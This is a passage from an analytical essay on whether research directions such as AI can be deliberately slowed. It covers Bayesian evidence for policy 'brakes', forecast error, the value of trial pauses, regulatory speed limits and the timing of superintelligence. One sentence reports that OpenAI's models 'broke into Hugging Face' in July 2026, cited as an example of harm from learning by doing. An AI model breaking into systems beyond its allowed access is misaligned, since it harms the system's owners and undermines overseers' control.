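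An observer starts with a 30 per cent probability that some research direction has a tractable brake. A government then restricts the work, and the country's publications fall. The observer thinks this had a probability of 0.8 if a tractable brake exists and 0.6 if it doesn't. The new probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.36

Suppose that the observer had seen something else instead. Before the restriction, independent forecasters named a date by which they were 95 per cent sure that somebody in the world would reach a certain milestone if nobody slowed the work. That date passes and nobody has reached it. If the probability of this was 0.5 with a tractable brake and 0.05 without one, then

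(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.81

The fall in publications should change one's mind only a little, because it would probably happen even if the work only moved elsewhere, as some of it may have done under the American stem cell rule. A missed milestone is much more informative because work done elsewhere would still count towards meeting it. If the research can be slowed, the probability of a missed milestone is only 0.5, since the government may have chosen the wrong measure or the delay may be too short to exceed the forecasters' margin. If it can't be slowed, the probability is 0.05, which is the forecasters' own error rate if they are as reliable as they claim.

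An observer who saw both would reach 85 per cent if the two observations were independent, but less if a recession could have caused both.

Someone has to choose, preferably in advance, how much confidence would settle the question. If a probability of 90 per cent counts as yes and 10 per cent counts as no, an observer who starts at 30 per cent needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 21 to reach yes, or about 0.25 to reach no. Reaching yes would take eleven independent observations as weak as the fall in publications, but one missed milestone would provide most of the evidence needed.

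### One failure and one success

One failed measure is weak evidence that no tractable brake exists. Suppose that a tractable brake, if there is one, is equally likely to be any of five measures. If a government tries one of them, the chance that it plainly fails is 0.8 if a tractable brake exists and 1 if none does. Someone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that one exists should therefore lower that estimate only to 26 per cent after one failure, and to 8 per cent after four different measures have failed. In practice the first failure may deserve more weight, because measures often fail for a shared reason. If a ban failed because nobody could see the work, a licensing scheme would probably fail too. An unclear failure, such as a two-week pause with no visible slowdown, deserves much less weight.

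One clear success has a larger effect, because the hypothesis is only that a tractable brake exists. If a measure delayed a capability worldwide without excessive harm or expense, such a brake existed at that time for the people who applied it. It may no longer work if somebody has since found a substitute for the scarce input or another country has learned to do the work. A success also doesn't show how often brakes work, especially since the historical record omits some cases of restraint and mislabels others.

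### When a finding transfers

A finding about one technology is useful for another if the two have similar points of control, incentives, numbers of actors and speeds of progress. For example, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate can slow a technology that takes twenty years to mature, but it would arrive too late for one that takes four. Similarly, a request that worked on the few laboratories able to recombine DNA in 1974 might not work on thousands of companies.

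Researchers who forecast energy costs use a procedure that could be adapted for brakes. When a technology is too new to have its own cost record, they ask experts to rate how complex its design is and how much each installation must be customised, then use the past cost trends of technologies with similar ratings. Sievert and colleagues tested this on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels in a 2026 paper, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, and the projected cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100 per cent with actual costs. This is encouraging, although they tested only three technologies and wide ranges are more likely to overlap with actual costs. An assessor of brakes would rate a new technology on the four conditions before looking up what happened to similar ones. The result would be much less precise, because there are far fewer well-documented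 brakes than cost records.

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas judges that the features that helped states hold back past technologies on their own seem absent or weaker in artificial intelligence (AI). AI also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. He concludes that past cases suggest measures to try but don't show exactly what to do.

A more basic objection is that there are almost no precedents for extremely valuable, general technologies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to replace most human labour could raise economic output tenfold or more, and that few if any past technologies had such potential. They think the closest parallels may be early farming and the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England banned machine exports and the emigration of skilled workers to keep that machinery to itself.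 But from the 1780s to the 1840s, people frequently smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left anyway. By the 1840s the government saw the bans as futile and repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England did not meaningfully slow the spread of its technology.

The English case is good evidence that large economic gains can defeat a ban when the knowledge fits in a worker's head. It is weaker evidence that the bans caused no delay, because smuggling shows that machines got out despite the bans, but not when other countries would have had them otherwise. England was also using the machines as fast as it could, so we can learn little from the bans about slowing an invention in the first place.

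One reply to the objection is that no single past technology has to match the new one in every respect, because an assessor can use a different case to test each claim in the chain. Nuclear weapons can serve as the case for a scarce input that states badly want, and encryption as the case for knowledge that anyone can copy. Erdil and Besiroglu reason similarly when they argue that we should expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control than like nuclear energy regulation, because the economic and military incentives are so strong. They call arms control quite imperfect, since it has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. The think tank CNAS, in a June 2026 report, judges efforts to prevent that spread relatively successful so far. The two judgements use different standards, and the one CNAS uses is closer to the question of delay. Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether regulation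 could prevent explosive growth for several decades, and they accept that it may delay AI's economic impact. Their doubts therefore count for little against a measure that only has to gain a few years.

A serious weakness of partial analogies is that the conditions may interact. An export check that stops smugglers who stand to gain a thousand dollars may not stop those who stand to gain a million. A finding about another technology should therefore count for less. Suppose a brake succeeds on another technology. If the two technologies are alike, that success had a probability of 0.5 with a tractable brake on the new technology and 0.05 without one. If they are not alike, the probability was 0.2 either way. An observer who gives even odds that they are alike should average these figures, which gives 0.35 and 0.125. The likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 2.8, and a 30 per cent probability that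 the new technology has a tractable brake rises to 55 per cent instead of 81.

### Forecasts in place of the missing date

When displaced work can go anywhere, every comparison field may be affected by it. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, study this problem for public policy in general. One of their examples is police protection in Buenos Aires after a 1994 terrorist attack on a Jewish centre. The police may have reduced car theft on the streets they protected, but thieves may have moved to nearby streets or avoided those too. Either way, the nearby streets are a poor guide to what would have happened without the police. A forecast from earlier data avoids this problem because it doesn't use streets the policy may have affected as a comparison, so an analyst can estimate the total effect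 without knowing where the thieves went. But the analyst must assume that the earlier pattern would have continued, which Celli and colleagues consider credible mainly in the short term.

Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, work out what such a forecast has to get right. For a policy that affects everyone, they forecast each person's or region's outcome from its own past and average the differences:

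effect = average of (actual outcome − forecast outcome)

Individual forecasts can be wrong as long as the forecasts are right on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But an unforeseeable shock that hits everyone after the policy begins, such as a pandemic, would look like an effect of the policy. One suggested check is a placebo test, in which the analyst pretends that the policy began earlier than it did. If the test shows an effect before the policy actually began, the forecasts are biased.

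Averaging out forecast errors is harder for a research direction, because there may be only one milestone. If forecasts of arrival dates are typically wrong by two years, the average over sixteen independent attempts to slow research would be wrong by only about six months. For a single attempt the error would still be about two years, so the forecast's accuracy matters as much as its freedom from bias.

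The best evidence on accuracy covers the cost of existing technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took historical data on 53 technologies, pretended not to know what came next, and compared their forecasts with the outcomes. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical shock and the analyst estimates the trend from m years of data, a forecast n years ahead has

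error variance = K² × (n + n²/m)

The n comes from future shocks, and n²/m from error in the estimated trend. As an illustration, suppose that cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, K is 0.1 and m is 20:

| Years ahead | Standard error, in years of normal progress | Lag that chance alone would produce one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.1 years |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.4 years |
| 20 | 6.3 | 10.4 years |

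After five years, the technology would have to have almost stood still, leaving it about four years behind schedule, before the lag counted as a miss. A 12 per cent cut in the rate of progress would put it only about seven months behind. Halving K would halve every lag in the table, so forecasts are more useful for technologies that improve smoothly. But Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the real errors larger than the basic formula implies.

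Expert judgement is often the only option for a capability that nobody has yet achieved, but experts tend to be too confident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that outcomes too often fall outside the ranges experts give. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. A panel of eight experts later judged only about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Albright (2002) published the panel's results in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* They varied a great deal by field, with about 80 per cent correct in computers and communication.

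Such error rates greatly weaken the missed milestone in the Bayesian example. The next table keeps the brake equally effective but changes how often forecasts miss when there is no brake:

| Forecasts that miss without a brake | Record with a similar error rate | Probability of a tractable brake after a miss, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None; the assumption made above | 81% |
| 20% | Kahn and Wiener on computers and communication | 55% |
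| 55% | Kahn and Wiener on all fields | 37% |

If forecasts of a milestone have an error rate of 55 per cent, missing the milestone is hardly stronger evidence than a fall in one country's publications. Forecasters who claim an error rate of 5 per cent therefore need a record of similar forecasts before anyone relies on that figure.

The error rate also depends on what counts as success. The Japanese government regularly surveys experts about technologies up to 30 years ahead, and NISTEP, its science policy institute, describes how twelve panels later classified old topics as fully, partially or not realised. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), about 68 per cent of the topics in the 1991 survey were at least partially realised roughly twenty years later, but only 10 per cent fully. Experts expected some topics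 to take longer than twenty years, so not every topic that fell short was a wrong forecast. But if the milestone is loosely defined, the same forecasts can be reported as fairly accurate or very inaccurate.

Forecasting bias is harder to correct for because it doesn't always run in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions that experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) answered in 2022. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. But superforecasters overestimated climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure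 was 0.01 million. Adjusting the AI forecast to correct for the carbon capture error would have made it less accurate. Few people, if any, were trying to slow carbon capture, but if it had been banned, the ban's supporters could have cited the 97 per cent shortfall as evidence that the ban worked.

A forecast that is too slow can hide a real delay. If a technology would have arrived three years before its forecast date and a brake delayed it by two, it would still arrive a year early, and the brake would appear to have failed. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all the energy technologies they studied, though the models did better. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* adds that the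 comparison covered at most ten years and six technologies, so it doesn't prove that models are generally better.

Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than predicted, but without an unbiased forecast, the shortfall doesn't show how much deliberate restraint slowed the spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a future with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, according to *Nuclear Phobia*, and today there are about ten. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) finds that forecasts of the bomb's spread were persistently inaccurate and mostly too pessimistic. Treaties and political pressure may have prevented some of the spread, or the forecasters may have exaggerated it from the start. The warnings may also have prompted measures that kept them from coming true.

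Organisers can limit these problems by using short horizons and numerical data. Mullins reports earlier findings that technology forecasts were less accurate beyond ten years and more accurate when they used quantitative information. Publishing several forecasts based on different assumptions also helps. In *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, equally defensible models gave materially different cost projections even with the same assumed learning rate. But agreement between models is only mildly reassuring. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative production usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so an observer who counts them as two independent confirmations will be too confident.

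### What to look for

These observations would strongly favour the view that a research direction can be slowed:

- A milestone arrives worldwide well after the date given by forecasters with a good record in that field, while similar unrestricted fields keep to their forecasts.
- Worldwide progress slows when a brake is applied, recovers when it is released, and slows again when it returns, as somebody predicted beforehand.
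- Several capable groups with money and a strong motive try for years to get round a point of control, and fail.

These would strongly favour the view that it cannot, at least with the known brakes:

- Somebody finds a cheap, hard-to-monitor route that avoids every input anyone could control.
- All the leading countries apply a strict brake and inspectors confirm that the known work has fallen, but the capability still arrives on its forecast date, in a trial large enough to reveal a useful delay.
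- Several brakes that rely on different points of control fail, each because other people quickly take up the work.

Other observations look decisive but are not:

| Observation | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|
| One country's publications or spending collapse | The work may have moved, gone secret or found another funder |
| Every participant keeps to a short pause | A longer pause would cost them more |
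| A short pause causes no visible slowdown | The test would probably have missed one |
| A famous ban fails | Another measure might have worked |
| Nobody has built a technology that people once feared | It may never have worked or been worth building |
| A technology misses its promoters' target date | Promoters have reasons to be optimistic |
| The capability arrives on the forecast date despite a brake | Without the brake, it might have arrived early |

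## What a trial postponement is worth

Evidence, however strong, is worth paying for only if it might change a decision. If that decision is expensive, even weak evidence can be worth buying. Economists therefore define the value of information as the payoff people can expect if they choose a plan after seeing a test result, minus the payoff they can expect if they choose without it. This is the most anyone should pay for the test.

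As an invented example, a government wants to keep a dangerous capability away while it prepares a defence. If it relies on a brake and the brake works, the payoff is 100. If the brake fails, the capability arrives before the defence is ready and the payoff is −50. Another plan, which doesn't need the brake, pays 20 in either case. The government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the brake works, so

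relying on the brake = 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10

It should choose the other plan and take the 20. With a perfect test, it would rely on the brake only when the brake works:

with a perfect test = 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52

The perfect test is therefore worth up to 32. A more realistic trial might give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the brake works. It reports success with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. After such a report the chance that the brake works is 0.32 / 0.44, or 73 per cent, and relying on it pays 59.1 on average. After a report of failure the chance is only 14 per cent, and the government keeps to the other plan:

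with the realistic trial = 0.44 × 59.1 + 0.56 × 20 = 37.2

This trial is worth up to 17.2, a little over half as much as a perfect one.

The government should rely on the brake only if the chance that it works is above 47 per cent, so a trial has value only if its result could move the estimate across that line. The next table keeps the payoffs and the accuracy of 80 per cent but changes what the government believes beforehand:

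| Chance that the brake works, before the trial | Best payoff without a trial | Payoff with the trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 21.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 20 | 37.2 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| 60% | 40 | 52.8 | 12.8 |
| 80% | 70 | 70 | 0 |

A government that starts at 10 per cent would rise only to 31 per cent after a report of success, and one that starts at 80 per cent would fall only to 50 per cent after a report of failure. Neither would change its plan, so neither should pay for the trial. The trial's value also depends on its accuracy. For a government that starts at 40 per cent, a trial that is right less than 57 per cent of the time is worth nothing. The two-week stop in the earlier example could report success about 9 per cent of the time when the brake works and 5 per cent when it doesn't. A trial with those rates is worth 0.8.

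A trial is also worthless if the people in charge will ignore it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that safety tests for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, help only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In its model, developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer, and the best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Developers who fix the launch date in advance can't use the results this way.

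The trial is worth running only if the losses it causes total less than 17.2. Much of the loss occurs only if the brake works. If the brake fails because other people take over the work, the capability arrives on time and the world forgoes few of its benefits, although the people who stopped lose out. If the delay causes a loss of 15 when the brake works and none when it doesn't, the expected loss is 0.4 × 15 = 6. The trial may also weaken the brake. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. If the trial ruined one working brake in five, the trial's value would fall from 17.2 to 7.6, or to 1.6 after subtracting the expected loss from delay.

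### Keeping a choice open

A trial postponement teaches people about whether the research can be slowed. While they wait, they may also learn about the technology, which is valuable in itself. In a 1974 paper on developing natural land, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a planner who simply averages the possible outcomes will be too ready to take an irreversible step. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

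A simple case shows how large the effect can be. A new technology has a 60 per cent chance of being good, which is worth 100, and a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, which is worth −120. Nobody can withdraw it after release. A year's wait would reveal which it is, but would lose a tenth of the benefits:

release now = 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

wait a year, then decide = 0.6 × 90 = 54

Releasing now has a positive average outcome, but waiting is better by 42, which is the option value. If people could withdraw the technology after a year, with only a tenth of the harm done, releasing it now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12 = 55.2, slightly more than waiting. In this example, then, the danger justifies delay only because the release is irreversible.

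The value of postponement also depends on people learning something during the year. If they could learn only by using the technology, they would know no more after a year, and waiting would reduce the 12 to 10.8. Postponement also can't always be reversed. Bostrom lists a brief moratorium hardening into a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong. Some small firms stayed out of technical areas for many years after the American government lifted its wartime secrecy orders, and people who die waiting for a cure can never benefit from it.

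### Technology speed limits

Arrow, Fisher and Henry focused mainly on information that arrives as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine this with information that comes from using or developing the technology on a larger scale. They call these learning by waiting and learning by doing. Waiting postpones the benefits, while doing risks irreversibly expanding something harmful. The two can also interact, since a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for several years.

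In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm learns at least as much about it as the regulator does, but the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. The firm is more eager to proceed than society is, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or captures an outsized share of the benefits.

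They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology in each period. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It raises the cap more quickly after good news and more slowly after bad. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and can go as slowly as it likes.

Theorem 1 proves that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however keen it is within the model's limits. No policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then society can do no better than the path the regulator would have chosen. The harder part of the proof shows that, under this policy, society never does worse than that when the firm knows more than the regulator.

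In the example above, suppose the firm gets all of the gains but bears half of the harm. Immediate release is then worth it to the firm if the chance that the technology is good exceeds 37.5 per cent, but worth it to society only if that chance exceeds 55 per cent. Any news bad enough to stop the firm would therefore also make society want it to stop, so the regulator can safely let the firm go more slowly than the cap without asking why.

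Theorem 2 shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Other policies can give the same guarantee at the start, for instance by adding payments that vary below the cap, but the regulator could later do better by changing them. A firm that expected such a change might alter its behaviour to influence the new policy.

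These results are strong given how little the regulator has to know, but they concern the worst case. A regulator that understood the firm well might do better on average with another policy. The results also hold only when the firm is too eager. A cap does nothing about people who are too cautious, as the ethics boards in the vaccine case may have been.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the cap works, which is the main limitation for anyone interested in brakes. In their model, a firm that exceeds the cap faces an infinite penalty, and there is no second firm abroad to take over the work. They leave open who should set the cap and how anyone would monitor and enforce it. Their theorems therefore help to show what a working brake is worth, but not whether one exists. In the first example, they are relevant to the payoff of 100 but not to the 40 per cent.

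They also judge that the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause now looks premature, because more powerful AI systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That incident is an example of learning by doing, and it shows that learning this way can involve harm.

### What people lose by waiting

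Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* gives the largest estimate of what delay loses. If humanity will one day settle other galaxies, every moment of delay loses an enormous number of lives that people could have lived there. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. On his estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The conclusion follows if possible future people count as much as present ones and the delay reduces the risk.

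Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now, which changes the advice. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease, since without it everyone now living will die fairly soon. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years and supposes that a successful superintelligence would raise it to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everybody was below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97 per cent. This compares only averages, and few people would accept such a gamble. Bostrom also models risk-averse people, for whom the best waiting times are usually longer.

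At his figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 2.4 million people, or 0.03 per cent of the world's population, would die during a two-week trial pause. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a two-week delay would have to cut the risk of universal death by about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Nobody knows whether a two-week pause would do that. If the field then made up the lost time, superintelligence would arrive no later, and few of these deaths would count against the pause.

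When safety research steadily reduces the risk, the question becomes how long to wait. The waiting times in the simpler versions of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* follow from one rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying now (1/40), m₁ is the chance after a successful launch (1/1400), ρ is the discount rate and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The discount rate measures how much less people care about a year of life for each year they have to wait for it. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best waiting times are:

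| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The top row shows how much the discount rate can matter. At 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A 50 per cent chance of the 1,400 years is worth 16, so people are better off keeping the 40. Discounting makes people less willing to take the risk here because most of the gain is in the distant future. If life after the launch were also twice as good, they would benefit soon after launching, so they should launch at once instead of waiting 29.1 years.

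People also differ in how long they can wait. The old, the sick and the poor have less time and less to lose, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. He bases this on their interests and accepts that what people say they want may differ. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that he is 58 and worries that advanced AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

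### Stopping all science for a year

Clancy includes future generations but measures the benefits of ordinary science, such as higher incomes and longer lives. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become useful technology in the leading countries and another 54 to reach the average person.

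The danger he sets against these benefits is that science may soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He asks whether people would be better off if all science stopped for a year, which would postpone the danger by a year. In a simplified version, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125 per cent through income and 0.261 per cent through health. It also brings the danger forward by a year, which adds a risk d of losing both lives. The two sides balance when

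2 × d = 0.125% + 0.261%

or d = 0.19 per cent. The full models give a break-even point of 0.13 to 0.15 per cent extra deaths a year. Forecasts from a large tournament imply far fewer, about 0.002 per cent according to superforecasters and 0.04 per cent according to biosecurity experts. If engineered viruses only killed people in this way, stopping science would be a bad bargain on either forecast.

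The possibility of human extinction makes the answer much less clear, because it would also destroy whatever future lies beyond the period that Clancy can model. He measures the value of that future in years of the whole world's present welfare:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Implied risk of extinction each year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Stopping science is better if the future is worth more than | 19,000–91,000 years | 95–472 years |
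| Discount rate that gives the lower figure | About 0.05% | About 1.4% |

Somebody who discounts the future at 1 per cent a year would therefore favour the stop if they accept both the experts' forecast and Clancy's more realistic model of health, which gives the lower figures. They would oppose it if they accept the superforecasters' forecast. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. But nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so a disagreement of more than a hundredfold is hard to resolve.

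A higher discount rate favours speed in this table but waiting in the one based on Bostrom's model, because the distant future plays a different role in each. In Bostrom's model, launching could give existing people a long future, so discounting shrinks the reward for taking the risk. Clancy's model treats a long future as something science endangers, so discounting shrinks the possible loss. Impatient people therefore won't necessarily want faster progress.

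Clancy's figures also greatly overstate the benefits that most brakes would give up, because he considers stopping all of science and most brakes would have a much narrower target. As an invented example, if one research direction produced 2 per cent of the benefits of science and all of the new danger, the break-even point for stopping that direction alone would be about 0.0026 per cent extra deaths a year, rather than 0.13. This is close to the superforecasters' figure and far below the experts', so stopping it could be worthwhile even without any risk of extinction.

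### How much risk the delay removes

A delay is valuable only if it leaves people safer. Clancy points out that if scientists have already published everything a terrorist would need, stopping science gives up its benefits without postponing the danger. A general slowdown could even lengthen the dangerous period by holding back vaccines and other defences. The biosecurity experts' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of a major engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41 per cent in 2030–2050 to 0.13 per cent by 2100. If scientific progress causes this fall, slower science would postpone it.

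Koh and Sanguanmoo describe an extension of their model in which waiting gives people time to make a bad technology safe, and they say their theorems still hold. The best cap then depends on how quickly the technology is made safe, which the regulator has to estimate.

The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research on superintelligence to go much faster once developers have the system to study. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent. The risk falls by 5 per cent of its value each year until the system exists, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent for the next year. Under these assumptions, a pause of 1.3 years once the system exists cuts the risk from 39 to 20 per cent. Safety work of the same length at the start would cut it only from 50 to 47 per cent.

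These rates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a trial postponement held years in advance will do little to reduce the risk directly. Its value will come almost entirely from what people learn about pausing the research, and that knowledge would be most useful when the later pause is due. A developer that plans to move quickly and then stop for 1.3 years is relying on being able to stop. If nobody has tested this, the developer may discover that it can't when there is no time left to prepare anything else.

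## Whether postponement by trial and error is permissible

A developer can learn in advance whether it is able to stop, but only by delaying work that other people may be waiting for, most of whom will have had no say in the decision. Whether this is permissible depends partly on what is being tested. An engineer who builds a small reactor to see what goes wrong is testing a technology, while a government that suspends reactor research for a year to see whether the work moves abroad is testing a way of slowing research. Writers on risk have mostly argued about the first kind of test, and their arguments don't always apply to the second.

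### Learning from mistakes

The best-known defence of trial and error is the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*. He argues that taking risks makes life safer, because nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong with a new technology. People discover its dangers by trying it, preferably on a small scale, and then repair the damage and improve the design. A society that permits fewer trials has fewer mistakes to learn from, so more of its existing errors go uncorrected. Wildavsky defines resilience as learning from error how to recover in better shape. He thinks it is usually a better strategy than prevention, though he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

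Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, denied that the accident invalidated his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". Later evidence supported him. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, report that people living within fifty miles received an average dose below 1 per cent of their yearly background radiation. The accident also exposed faults in management, maintenance, operation and design, so the industry could learn a lot with little harm to public health. But Wildavsky could not have known this when he wrote, and an accident that people survive is poor evidence about the risk of unsurvivable ones.

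*Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety* (Rothenberg, 1993), a critical examination of the theory, describes Wildavsky as preferring to alleviate damage through market processes rather than have regulators anticipate it. This preference assumes that there will be survivors to compensate and someone able to pay them.

Wildavsky's argument works well against a long ban, which prevents the small failures that people would learn from. It is much weaker against a short trial postponement, which is a small experiment whose mistakes people can usually correct. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct is also a weaker objection to a short postponement, because a company can still build a factory it has postponed but will be reluctant to close it once it is built. But a ban can become as hard to reverse as a technology, because once a regulator has staff to enforce it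 and some companies profit from the lack of competition, both have a reason to defend it.

In their study of how the United States had handled five technological risks, Morone and Woodhouse were surprised by how much people had learned about pesticides through trial and error. They had expected trial and error to do badly because some mistakes affect the whole planet, some are irreversible, and some take decades to show up. Soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists netted a tree with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that many of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers to wait until their trees had finished blossoming before spraying. Other mistakes took longer to discover. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate. Such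 delays slowed learning by trial and error but did not prevent it.

Morone and Woodhouse recommend a more careful version of trial and error, which Woodhouse elsewhere calls intelligent trial and error. Its users first take precautions against the worst outcome, erring on the side of safety. They test for dangers instead of waiting for accidents, start with the most important risks, and change the rules as they learn. American rules on recombinant DNA came closest to this. The National Institutes of Health at first prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others. As experience accumulated without any known harm to health, it eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. Rules for nuclear reactors instead became stricter. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the risks of recombinant DNA, which were easier to contain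 and test.

A complete stop to research can make it hard to learn whether the stop is still needed. In the recombinant DNA case, the evidence that justified relaxing the rules came from experiments that the rules allowed. If the government had stopped all the work, it would have learned little about whether the work was safe, and it might have had no better reason to end the ban after five years than after one.

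Slowing down can also make trial and error work better. Suppose a product has a defect that takes ten years to show. If the number of users doubles every two years, 32 times as many people will be using the product when the defect appears as at launch. If the number doubles every five years, only four times as many will. In nuclear power, manufacturers designed and sold 1,000-megawatt reactors without waiting to gain much operating experience with smaller ones. Someone who agrees with Wildavsky that people learn from mistakes should therefore want people to have time to notice them.

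### Mistakes that nobody survives

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom objects to relying on trial and error for disasters that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. For these, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He argues that people have to foresee the danger and act first, rather than wait and limit the damage, and be willing to bear the moral and economic costs.

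He distinguishes terminal risks from endurable ones, which may be horrific but leave survivors who can recover. Human attitudes to risk developed through long experience of endurable disasters such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. The American record on pesticides and reactors is good, but it supports only limited conclusions about terminal risks, because no society can recover from a terminal disaster.

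It is hard to decide when a danger is plausible enough for this reasoning to apply. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That later proved physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because a risk depends on what people know. If every such worry justified a halt, people could halt almost anything, so the argument needs some threshold of probability. An essay published by the IEET, a technology think tank, criticizes Bostrom for treating risk as a threat and neglecting the opportunities that come with it. This is a fair reason to set the threshold carefully, since some of the lost opportunities might have made people safer, but it doesn't answer his point about learning.

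Bostrom objects to using trial and error on the danger itself, but a trial postponement tests whether research can be slowed. If postponement has to work the first time it is needed, his argument is a reason to test it while failure is still harmless.

### Which mistakes people can undo

The choice involves four possible mistakes, and people can undo some of them more easily than others:

| Mistake | What people can still do | What they cannot recover |
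|---|---|---|
| Postponing harmless research | Resume it | Benefits that some people did not live to receive |
| Allowing research that proves dangerous | Restrict its use, if the harm is limited | Anything lost in a terminal disaster |
| Relying on an untested brake that fails | Try another, if there is time | The time they spent relying on it |
| Ruining a good brake by testing it | Look for a replacement | The surprise or trust on which it depended |

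A government can usually end a needless postponement, but it cannot try again to slow the research after a terminal disaster. This favours testing postponement. How strongly depends on how often a postponement can be undone, and there are at least four ways in which ending one may fail to undo its effects.

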